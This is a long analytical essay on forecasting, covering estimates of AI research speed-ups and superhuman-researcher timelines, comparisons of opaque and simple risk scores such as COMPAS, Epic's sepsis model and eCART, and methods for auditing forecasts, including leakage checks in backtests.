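The milestones differ, so the dates are only roughly comparable. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland's forecast moved about as much as Kokotajlo's that spring, partly because the group had shortened its assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to about four. Extending METR's trend line by hand would have led to a similar revision, since the many-part model's biggest uncertainty came from that simple trend.

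### What only the laboratories can measure

Public benchmarks are becoming less useful for settling these disputes because the best models solve most of their tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are getting harder to measure. In autumn 2026, three leading companies released or shared internal evidence.

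Decrypt reported in October that Google DeepMind's internal index of AI capabilities had risen at a constant rate. The company had seen no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Outsiders can't recalculate the index or check which tests went into it.

Anthropic gave METR access to its models' scores on a similar index, and METR found that progress had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). METR thought AI had probably caused much of the speedup but had no decisive evidence, and it could not publish most of the data. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with different trend lines and found that it was also quite consistent with Anthropic's progress jumping with its new and larger Mythos models, then continuing at 1.63 times the earlier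 rate.

OpenAI published something more basic. In November its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. It is a log score with the sign reversed:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the actual i-th piece of text, and a lower loss is better. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct next piece rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the last model.

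In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) compared the losses of 13 models on the same private sample of OpenAI's own code. They fitted two straight lines and estimated from the data when the slope changed. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast.

The slower of these rates, 0.022 a year, is an average over a very uneven period. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were released a few months apart. That is more than three and a half years of progress at the average rate, so loss must have improved very little over most of the next three years. The sevenfold acceleration is therefore partly due to how badly pretraining had stalled beforehand.

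In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous gw attributes the stall to OpenAI's failure to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president described the March 2026 model as two years of research coming to fruition at once. A company that fixes an old problem and has plenty of unused computing power could improve very quickly for a while without much help from AI, and gw thinks METR should have treated this as the default explanation. Published loss figures can show roughly when the pace changed, but not why.

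Loss also doesn't measure everything that makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply and pointed out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models learn to solve problems. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability.

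OpenAI's loss shows a sharp break in 2026, while two indices built from benchmark scores do not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers have suggested, only as a hypothesis, that the measures may disagree because models differ in how much they gain from writing a long answer, which loss doesn't capture.

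An outsider can repeat METR's regression on the 13 published losses but not the measurements, because the test text is private. An independent auditor could run several companies' models on the same hidden text and publish the scores. Until someone does that, comparing loss figures between companies means little, because some text is easier to predict.

### The November 2026 forecast

METR's work on Anthropic led the AI Futures Project to revise its forecast sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

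The main input is an estimate that AI has already made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. METR thought Anthropic's progress was about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a multiplicative scale, that gives 2^0.8, or 1.74. But METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3, and the same calculation gives 1.2 to 2.4 for that range.

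Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model, Kokotajlo's, had given a less than 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues reported this themselves and wrote that the model had been wrong, though they could not yet say why. A vendor with a secret model could have changed a parameter without disclosing the earlier forecast.

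They then compared several simple extrapolations with a filtered version of the full model:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in AI's research judgement, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in engineers' uplift for each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
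| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Engineers' self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |

The filter discards every simulated run that does not match METR's estimate. Fewer than 40 runs in 1,000 reached a speed-up of 1.7 even under Kokotajlo's settings, so the remaining runs rely on unusual combinations of assumptions and may match the estimate for the wrong reasons. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast moved later because many of the remaining runs had been growing faster than that.

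The five methods mostly agree, but they aren't independent. Several use data from Anthropic, all of them extrapolate from a recent acceleration, and the same people chose them. If the acceleration turns out to be temporary, all five dates will be too early, and averaging them won't help.

Anthropic's speed-up could well be temporary. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's progress also became about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and then continued at a steady rate. Anthropic's speed-up came about a year later and looks similar so far. On this reading, each company got a single boost from the same new training method at different times. Nobody credits coding agents for OpenAI's speed-up, because agents were not yet good enough in 2024.

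The two explanations lead to different predictions for 2027. If Anthropic got a single boost, its rate of progress should now stay roughly constant, as OpenAI's did. If AI is speeding up its own development, the rate should keep rising. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) describes the loop that would cause this, in which more capable AI does more research and the research makes AI more capable. He thinks METR's findings are strong evidence that full automation will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. METR could help show which explanation is right by repeating its assessment of Anthropic in mid-2027 and publishing the scores.

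OpenAI's loss record offers another test. According to overfeed.news, the company expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months at the rate since February 2026, or in 2.7 years at the earlier rate. Gw's explanation of a one-off recovery would be more likely if loss levels off above 0.70 during 2027. Timing engineers with and without AI would also measure uplift better than asking them how much faster they feel.

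The headline forecast will be harder to score. No company is likely to dismiss its researchers to test whether it has a Superhuman AI Researcher, so observers will have to judge without that test. The forecast also assumes no deliberate slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic are now discussing limits on the pace of development, and if they adopt them, reaching the milestone late will not show whether the model was wrong.

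Even a clear failure would be only modest evidence against the group. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of AI beating top experts at nearly everything before 2028 at 50%, and a sceptic puts it at 5%. If it happens, the odds that the first forecaster has the better model rise tenfold. If it doesn't, they fall only by about half, because the first forecaster gave that outcome a 50% chance and the sceptic gave it 95%.

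## How accurate opaque risk scores are beside simple ones

Courts and hospitals score thousands of people and find out within hours or years what happened to them, so they have many more outcomes to learn from than forecasters of AI progress do. Researchers have used these records to compare opaque risk scores with much simpler ones. A two-variable formula predicts reoffending about as well as the opaque COMPAS score. In hospitals, one complex proprietary score clearly beats a public points table, but another that is more widely available does worse than the table.

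### Points tables and AUC

A prisoner or patient usually has only one risk score, so there are no other forecasts to average. The natural baseline is instead a short points table or a formula with two or three variables. Like the simple average, it is easy to recalculate and leaves little room for estimation error. Dawes's equal-weight models are baselines of the same kind.

*Psychological AI* describes a method for building simple risk scores, called "select-regress-and-round", when discussing how to predict which defendants will fail to appear in court. The designer picks a few variables, estimates their weights by regression and rounds the weights to whole numbers. Rounding loses some precision, but much of that precision may be noise.

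Goel and colleagues built a similar table from records of police stops in New York. They began with a regression that used 7,705 variables to predict whether a stopped person was carrying a weapon, and eventually cut it down to three. A suspicious object adds 3 points, while a suspicious bulge and sights or sounds of criminal activity add 1 point each. An officer searches the person if the total reaches a fixed threshold.

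A table this short can be too coarse. In *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) found that a threshold of 1 meant searching more than 30% of the people stopped, while searches at any higher threshold found less than a quarter of the weapons. With their own short lists of rules, searching fewer than 25% of the people was enough to find at least 40% of the weapons. A complex model that beats a coarse points table may therefore do no better than another simple method.

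Many of these tests report accuracy, the share of yes-or-no predictions that turn out right. This is a poor measure for rare outcomes. If 11% of defendants commit a violent crime, someone who predicts that nobody will is right 89% of the time.

Researchers therefore often use the AUC, or area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case, such as a person who reoffends, has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two people who reoffend score 8 and 4, and three who do not reoffend score 6, 3 and 2. There are six ways to pair a reoffender with a non-reoffender, and the reoffender has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A tie counts as half. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

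The AUC depends only on how a score ranks people by risk. Halving everyone's estimated risk would leave it unchanged, so a score with a high AUC can still be badly calibrated.

### COMPAS against two variables

The best-known comparisons use records from Broward County, Florida. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) explains that ProPublica's journalists gathered data on people arrested in 2013 or 2014 who had a COMPAS score, then looked for new arrests through March 2016. The file most researchers use has 7,214 defendants, according to *Predicting Crime*.

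In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College published a study of 1,000 of these defendants. They paid 400 people online to read short descriptions of 50 defendants each and predict whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. This produced about 20 predictions per defendant. The descriptions gave seven facts, including age, sex and criminal history.

In Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), individual participants were right about 62% of the time. Aggregating their answers by majority vote for each defendant raised this to 67%, compared with 65.2% for COMPAS.

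The crowd's lead over COMPAS could easily be luck. The two disagreed about 308 of the 1,000 defendants. The crowd was right in roughly 163 of those cases and COMPAS in roughly 145. If a coin toss had decided which was right each time, a gap at least that large would appear about a third of the time.

Dressel and Farid also fitted a logistic regression to the same seven facts. It was right 66.6% of the time, against 65.4% for COMPAS, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* A version with only age and the number of previous convictions did almost as well. Farid explains in Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018) that this version rates someone young with many convictions as high-risk.

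Angelino and colleagues, whose team included Rudin, had already reached a similar result with CORELS. When they restricted the program to age and previous convictions, it produced a list that nobody needs a calculator to use:

1. If the person has more than three previous convictions, predict a new offence.
2. If the person is under 25 and has two or three, predict a new offence.
3. Otherwise, predict none.

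They tested their lists by cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data serves once as the test set. Lists that could also use sex averaged 66.5% accuracy, against 66.0% for COMPAS. The two-variable list had comparable accuracy, and the program found the same list all ten times. Eight other algorithms, including random forests, which combine many decision trees, did not differ significantly in accuracy from CORELS.

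All these figures are low. About 48% of the defendants in Dressel and Farid's sample reoffended, so predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right 52% of the time. COMPAS was 13 points more accurate than that.

These tests also use only part of the information in a COMPAS score. The researchers counted any score of 5 or more on the ten-point scale as a "yes", so they treated a 5 and a 10 as the same prediction. The full scale might help a parole office choose whom to supervise most closely, which a yes-or-no list cannot do.

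### What the vendor and criminologists objected to

equivant replied that Dressel and Farid had probably developed and tested their two-variable formula on the same data. Overfitting is unlikely to explain the result, because a regression with two variables has very little freedom to fit accidents in thousands of cases. Angelino and colleagues scored their lists on separate data, and accuracy on the data used to build their models was never more than about one point higher.

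A stronger version of the complaint is that the simple models were trained and tested only in Broward County, whereas COMPAS is meant for use across the country. The simple models might be less accurate elsewhere, and the Broward results cannot rule this out. However, a court with its own records could refit a simple formula locally.

equivant also claimed that the study confirmed the quality of COMPAS, since crowds are known to predict well and COMPAS had matched one. It added that COMPAS reaches an AUC of 0.70, an increasingly accepted standard for such tools. Equal accuracy is indeed no evidence that COMPAS predicts badly. But a court that pays for it could apparently get the same accuracy from three lines of text.

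In *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues objected mainly to the comparison with people. Several of them had spent their careers on risk assessment, but none had ties to the vendor. They pointed out that participants saw almost only facts known to predict reoffending, while a judge has to pick these out of a thick file. Participants also learned after every answer whether they had been right, which judges seldom do. They earned $1 for the task and a $5 bonus for exceeding 65% accuracy, and its title, "Predicting Crime", may have attracted people who knew the subject.

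These criticisms do not affect the two-variable formula, which had no feedback or bonus. But Holsinger and colleagues also point out that age and past convictions cannot improve when someone stops drinking or finds work, so a score based on them, such as this formula's, cannot help a probation officer choose a treatment or see whether it has worked. They cite studies in which changes in other, broader scores tracked changes in reoffending, but they say relatively few changeable factors contribute to the COMPAS risk score.

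### When formulas beat people

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, tested whether the conditions in Dressel and Farid's study had helped that study's participants. Their own 645 participants made 32,250 predictions on four sets of cases, and only some, chosen at random, received feedback. The table gives accuracy for two of the sets, both from Broward County.

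| Method | Any new arrest (48% of cases) | Arrest for a violent crime (11% of cases) |
|---|---|---|
| People, without feedback | 62% | 60% |
| People, with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| Lin and colleagues' logistic regression | 68% | 89% |
| Predicting "no" for everyone | 52% | 89% |

The first column reproduces the 2018 result. In the second, participants did much worse because they overestimated the risk, even though the researchers repeatedly told them how rare violent rearrest was. Pooling their answers would not have removed an error that most of them shared. But neither COMPAS nor the regression was more accurate than predicting "no" for everyone, so this column is stronger evidence that people predicted poorly than that the algorithms predicted well.

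The other two sets came from states that used the LSI-R, a scored checklist of factors such as employment and drug use. Some participants saw five facts about each person and others saw fifteen. The extra facts hardly helped participants rank the cases, but they did help a regression. In one state, 9% of those released went back to prison. When participants saw fifteen facts and got no feedback, the half they ranked as riskier contained 58% of those who went back, compared with 50% for a random half. The LSI-R's riskier half contained 74%, and the regression's contained 80%.

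Scientific American reported that researchers from the earlier study contested these findings. Even if correct, the findings support using a formula instead of unaided judgement, and an ordinary regression was the best or joint best method in every comparison described here. Lin and colleagues fitted the regression to similar cases, which gave it a local advantage over the established tools. The LSI-R results also suggest that two variables are sometimes too few, and that the strongest simple alternative may be a regression with fifteen.

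Other research on reoffending has had similar results. *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a systematic review, found that logistic regression performed about as well as more complex methods such as random forests.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

These ties may arise because nobody has yet found the right algorithm. The Fragile Families Challenge, whose results appeared in 2020, tested this idea on other life outcomes. The organisers gave 160 research teams data from a long-running study of families and asked them to predict six outcomes, including whether a family would face eviction or a parent would lose a job. They held back some of the outcome data for scoring, so no team could tune its model on those data.

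*The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* describes the teams' methods as ranging from models based on social theory to algorithms that started with many variables. Even the best entries barely improved on a baseline with four variables. So many teams are unlikely to have all overlooked a standard technique that would have worked much better. But they all had the same data, so better data might still have helped.

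Raw scores would have made these predictions look better than they were. Eviction affected about 6% of families in the training data. A forecaster who gave every family a 6% risk would have a Brier score of 0.056, which looks excellent but requires no knowledge of any family. The organisers therefore used a measure that compares each model with such a forecaster:

R² = 1 − (model's Brier score / base rate's Brier score)

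An R² of 0.05 would mean that a model had lowered the score for eviction only from 0.056 to 0.054.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 families from the study to learn why their outcomes were hard to predict. They warn that predictions of life outcomes can be surprisingly inaccurate despite advances in AI. As with reoffending, some causes of these outcomes arise too late to be in the data, such as an illness after the last survey that leads a family to lose its home.

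Chance of this kind limits even a perfect model. Suppose half of a group have a true reoffending risk of 30% and the other half 70%, and a model identifies everyone's risk exactly. It will still be right about only 70% of them. Its AUC will also be 0.70, because a randomly chosen reoffender is in the higher-risk half 70% of the time and a randomly chosen non-reoffender 30% of the time:

AUC = 0.7 × 0.7 + ½ × (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.70

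An AUC of 0.70 can therefore come from a mediocre model of a predictable outcome or a perfect model of an unpredictable one. Farid thinks COMPAS has reached a limit on how well recidivism can be predicted. Many different algorithms produce similar results, which is consistent with his view, but collecting better variables could raise that limit.

### Epic's sepsis score

Hospitals measure patients constantly and learn quickly what happens to them, which should favour complex models. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a proprietary score for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for the score.

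In 2021 Wong, Otles and colleagues published a test of a sepsis risk score on 38,455 admissions at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of only 0.63. At the alert threshold they used, the score caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. Sepsis occurred in 6.6% of admissions. At these rates, the score would catch 22 of the 66 sepsis cases in 1,000 admissions and raise 159 false alarms.

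Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined this study with outside tests of several Epic tools:

| Epic tool | AUC reported by Epic | AUC in outside tests, pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
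| Deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 |

The choice of patients may explain some of the gaps. Two of the three end-of-life studies covered only people with cancer, whose risks are more alike and so harder to rank. The AUC was 0.82 in the third, which covered 215,731 older adults. The sepsis result is harder to explain this way, because it comes from more than 900,000 ordinary admissions. Accuracy also ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across hospitals.

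The first sepsis model was a fairly simple regression with fixed weights, so its failure is better evidence against secrecy and weak outside testing than against complexity. One possible cause was its use of antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics because they already suspect sepsis, so the score could rise after the doctor had noticed it. This is close to leakage, and a hospital that could see the list of variables could have questioned it.

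Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. Epic's own figures for the new version were 0.83 to 0.86, so this time outside testing broadly confirmed the vendor's claim.

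The improvement cannot be credited to the trees alone, because Epic also changed other parts of the method and all four health systems had tuned the model locally. The test also left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, because the model cannot score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so a threshold that caught 60% of the remaining cases would have caught about 42% of the total.

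False alarms remain common. At the threshold that caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the test, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was 14 points at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a patient with a score of 25 would have triggered an alert at Michigan but not at Emory. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

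### A points table against three proprietary scores

Wong and colleagues did not compare the new sepsis model with a points table. In *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) compared opaque and simple scores on a related task, predicting which patients would die or need intensive care within 24 hours. They used data from 362,926 admissions to seven hospital campuses in the Yale New Haven system. The simple scores included NEWS, a points table from Britain's Royal College of Physicians that a nurse can use without a computer.

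The table compares five of the scores. The last two columns use each score's threshold for moderate risk, and 16,693 patients deteriorated in all.

| Score | Type | AUC | Patients flagged | Deteriorating patients caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | Proprietary, many decision trees | 0.895 | 73,761 | 13,989 |
| NEWS | Public points table | 0.829 | 115,301 | 14,055 |
| Rothman Index | Proprietary | 0.828 | 76,287 | 11,805 |
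| Epic Deterioration Index | Proprietary | 0.808 | 121,471 | 13,685 |
| MEWS | Public points table | 0.757 | 131,572 | 13,792 |

Epic's index flagged more patients than NEWS but caught fewer of those who deteriorated. Epic has not disclosed how the index works, according to *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*, so a hospital that used it instead of NEWS had a less transparent and less accurate score.

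eCART is a real success for complexity. It caught almost exactly as many patients as NEWS while flagging 41,540 fewer, which would spare nurses a great deal of work. Edelson has an affiliation with AgileMD, the company that sells eCART, so independent tests would be valuable. A larger evaluation, *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, used about 133 million scores and found AUCs of 0.834 for eCART and 0.766 for NEWS. Both are lower than at Yale, but the gap is almost the same, at 0.068 against 0.066. An AUC depends heavily on the patients and the way researchers count repeated scores, so a buyer should compare only scores tested on the same cases.

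### Why complexity helps in some fields

eCART beats a points table, while COMPAS does not beat a two-variable model. The difference probably comes from the information about each case rather than the number of cases, since COMPAS has assessed more than a million people. A hospital record changes hour by hour, and a falling blood pressure combined with a rising pulse may signal danger when neither would alone. A flexible model can learn such combinations from thousands of examples. A criminal record contains fewer informative facts, and age and past convictions already account for most of their predictive value.

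The delay before the outcome also matters. eCART forecasts the next 24 hours, so little can happen between the measurement and the result, whereas a reoffending score covers two years in which jobs, friendships and policing can affect the outcome. A short delay also lets a hospital notice within weeks that a model has stopped working, while a court may need years.

Credit scoring falls between these cases. Lenders have many customers and detailed payment histories, but borrowers can take years to default. The traditional scorecard is a table of points. Even a slightly better model could be worth having. Suppose a lender approves 100,000 applicants, of whom 5.0% default under the scorecard and 4.8% under a complex model. The complex model would save the lender $1 million if each of the 200 avoided defaults costs $5,000. For a single applicant, the difference in accuracy would be too small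 to notice.

Lenders see repayments only from people they approved, so a rejected applicant who would have repaid never appears in the data as a mistake. Parole boards likewise cannot observe whether a prisoner they denied release would have reoffended. A model can therefore be accurate about the people it accepted and still be wrong about many of those it rejected.

### Equal accuracy with unequal errors

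Overall accuracy also doesn't show who bears the mistakes, and people tend to underestimate how many there are. *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring* describes a survey that asked, for instance, how many of 100 offenders at real risk of reoffending COMPAS would miss. Respondents generally guessed too low, and they would accept even fewer errors than they guessed.

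Suppose a court uses one simple rule that rates everyone with more than three previous convictions as high risk. In both group A and group B, 65% of the people rated high risk and 35% of those rated low risk reoffend. The only difference is that more people in group A have long records.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rated high risk | 600 | 400 |
| Rated high risk and reoffend | 390 | 260 |
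| Rated low risk and reoffend | 140 | 210 |
| Overall accuracy | 65% | 65% |
| Non-reoffenders rated high risk | 210 of 470 (45%) | 140 of 530 (26%) |
| Reoffenders rated low risk | 140 of 530 (26%) | 210 of 470 (45%) |

The rule is equally accurate for both groups, and a high rating means the same thing in each. Yet a person who would not reoffend is far more likely to get a high rating in group A. Any score with these properties faces the same problem. Let p be the share of a group who reoffend, v the share of high ratings that are correct and m the share of reoffenders whom the score misses. Then the share of non-reoffenders with a high rating is

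[p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × (1 − m)

If two groups have the same v and m but different p, this share must also differ between them, unless every high rating is correct. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* distinguishes at least six kinds of fairness and concludes that no method can satisfy all of them at once, except in trivial cases.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) recounts ProPublica's finding that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk COMPAS rating. Angelino and colleagues found similar gaps for their rule lists, which use only age, sex and past convictions. On average, black defendants in the data were younger than white defendants and had more past crimes (4.4 against 2.6). Dressel and Farid's participants, who did not see the defendants' race, made the same pattern of errors, and so did the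 two-variable formula.

A court could narrow the gap by requiring a longer record before giving someone in group A a high rating. Two people with identical records would then get different ratings because of their group, and a high rating would no longer mean the same thing in both groups.

The data may also be unfair, because they record arrests, not crimes. Dressel and Farid noted that black people are almost four times as likely as white people to be arrested for drug offences. Simple and complicated rules based on such records both inherit any bias in policing. But if a rule is public, anyone with the data can leave drug offences out of the count and see how much the gap shrinks and how much accuracy falls.

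## When added complexity is justified and how to audit it

Both eCART and Epic's deterioration index are proprietary, but only eCART predicted better than a free points table. A buyer can find out which kind of model a vendor is offering without seeing the code, provided she can get forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. The audit has eight steps:

1. Write down the baseline, the scoring rule and the smallest gain worth paying for.
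2. Collect dated forecasts from both methods before the outcomes.
3. Score both methods on the same questions at the same times.
4. Report the average difference with a confidence interval.
5. Look for ways the outcomes could have leaked into the forecasts.
6. Add or remove the model's parts one at a time, as far as the vendor allows.
7. Allow for the number of models and versions that anyone tried.
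8. Examine subgroups of questions or people, and keep checking for drift.

### Setting up the comparison

An opaque model should be compared with the best method the buyer could run herself at almost no cost. For a heavily traded market, that is probably the market price. For a crowd's forecasts, it may be a recency-weighted and extremised average, since a public formula of that kind roughly matched Metaculus's secret algorithm. A vendor whose model beats only the plain average may be charging for adjustments that anyone can make.

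The plan should also specify when to score the forecasts and how to handle missing ones. A vendor allowed to skip questions can look better by answering only the easy ones. If the plan fills each gap with the baseline's forecast, the vendor and the baseline score the same on that question, so skipping it gains nothing.

A vendor can keep its forecasts private until the questions resolve and still prove when it made them. It publishes a cryptographic hash of each forecast file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. A dishonest vendor could publish hashes for several sets of forecasts and later reveal only the best set, so the plan should say how many files to expect.

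### How many questions the test needs

The buyer subtracts the model's squared error from the baseline's on each question and averages the differences. Let d be the gain she wants to detect and s the standard deviation of the differences. The number of independent questions she needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s/d)² = 7.84 × (s/d)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gain if it is real. To detect a Brier gain of 0.005 when s is 0.1, she needs about 3,100 questions (7.84 × 400).

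| Gain to detect | s = 0.05 | s = 0.10 | s = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 50 | 200 | 440 |
| 0.010 | 200 | 780 | 1,760 |
| 0.005 | 780 | 3,100 | 7,100 |
| 0.002 | 4,900 | 19,600 | 44,100 |

The standard deviation depends mostly on how far apart the two forecasts are. It is typically 0.1 when they differ by about 15 percentage points. Closer forecasts make the comparison less noisy, but they also leave less to gain. If the forecasts differ by five points and the vendor's probabilities are exactly right, the expected gain is only 0.05², or 0.0025.

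Detecting a small gain takes far fewer questions when both methods are scored on the same ones. If each method's squared errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, a buyer who scored the methods on separate sets would need about 25,000 questions per method to detect a gain of 0.005.

Related questions provide less evidence than independent ones. Alur and colleagues' market test had 1,610 questions, but they came from 322 markets, each with forecasts for five dates. If the differences within a market have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,610 questions provide about as much evidence as 540 independent ones. An auditor can account for this with a bootstrap that recalculates the result on many random samples of whole markets rather than single questions. The market price beat Alur and colleagues' system by 0.015, three times the gain in the example, yet the paper reports a p-value of 0.057 for that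 lead.

A small test can be informative if the auditor reports an interval. With 500 independent questions and s = 0.1, a measured gain of 0.005 has a 95% interval from −0.004 to 0.014. The buyer still doesn't know whether the model helps, but she can reject a claim that it improves the score by 0.03.

### Presidential elections

For rare events, it may be impossible to collect a large enough sample. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, calculated that a forecaster who picks the winner 75% of the time needs 24 elections, or 96 years, for a 95% chance of having a better record than someone who tosses a coin. They assumed that the forecaster's skill never changes and that elections are independent, which both make skill easier to demonstrate.

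Telling two good forecasters apart takes far longer. If the favourite wins 89% of the time, a forecaster who always says 89% would need 2,588 years to have a 95% chance of a better Brier score than one who always says 85%.

Each election also produces 51 results from the states and Washington, DC, but these are not independent tests, because when polls are wrong in one state, they are often wrong in the same direction elsewhere. By the earlier formula for correlated errors, a correlation of 0.3 between states would make one election worth about three independent results, and adding county results would hardly help.

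Grimmer and colleagues ran simulations that treated FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the exact truth. Even then, distinguishing it from The Economist's model took 84 years of state results by Brier score, and more than 4,000 years by the average error in forecasts of the national electoral vote. A forecaster can also do better than a rival on the average state but worse on the national result, because a few large, close states matter most to that result.

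They also compared well-known polling models with a plain average of 10 to 16 forecasts per election based on "fundamentals", such as economic growth. From 2008 to 2020, the polling models missed the two-party vote by an average of 0.9 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for the plain average. The polling models were closer in the first two elections and the plain average was closer in the last two, but four elections are too few to settle which approach is better.

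An auditor could look for more data in congressional elections, but Grimmer and colleagues doubt that success there carries over to presidential races. A long track record can make up for not seeing how a model works, but presidential elections are so rare that nobody alive today will see a long enough one, which makes keeping the model secret especially hard to defend.

### Checking for leakage

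If a vendor deposits its forecasts before the outcome is known, the outcome cannot leak into them. Many vendors instead offer a backtest, in which a model forecasts past events and is supposed to use only information from before a chosen date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) warns that the outcome can leak into backtests in many ways, and that good results may not carry over to real forecasting.

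In an example from their own system, Alur and colleagues asked a search provider for information about the company Tapestry, excluding anything after 21 July 2024. The answer still included the share price from July 2025, because the provider had read a page with a live price display. One open model, OSS-120b, at first seemed the best they had tested on market questions, until they found that 17% of its news queries had leaked information about the outcome, affecting 57% of the questions.

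To measure leakage in the main system, they had a language model judge 4,411 search results, and it flagged 236. They also checked 502 results by hand. The model had flagged 81 of these, of which 16 were real leaks, and had missed another 9. From these figures they estimated that about 1.65% of all search results leaked.

The true leak rate was probably higher. Flagged results made up 16% of the sample that Alur and colleagues checked by hand but only 5% of the full set, so the sample overstates the share of leaks the judge caught. Nine of the 421 unflagged results in the sample contained leaks. At that rate, the judge missed about 89 leaks in the full set, whereas their estimate allows for 26. The overall leak rate would then be about 3%.

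Removing everything the judge had flagged changed the Brier score on ForecastBench only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. Replacing the forecast with 50% on every question that had at least five flags gave 0.1166. The leaks the judge caught therefore seem to have had little effect on the score, but neither check removes the leaks it missed. If 3% of questions had leaked completely and were otherwise typical, the score would have improved by about 0.0035, which is as large as the system's lead over the superforecasters' median.

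The judge was also looking for clear signs that the model knew the outcome, and weaker hints can help a forecaster a great deal. Suppose an honest forecast for an event that later happened would have been 40%, with a squared error of 0.36. If leaked information moves the forecast halfway to the truth, it becomes 70% and the error falls to 0.09. Half of the full movement thus removes three-quarters of the error. In general, moving a fraction w of the way to the truth reduces the squared error by

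honest squared error × w(2 − w)

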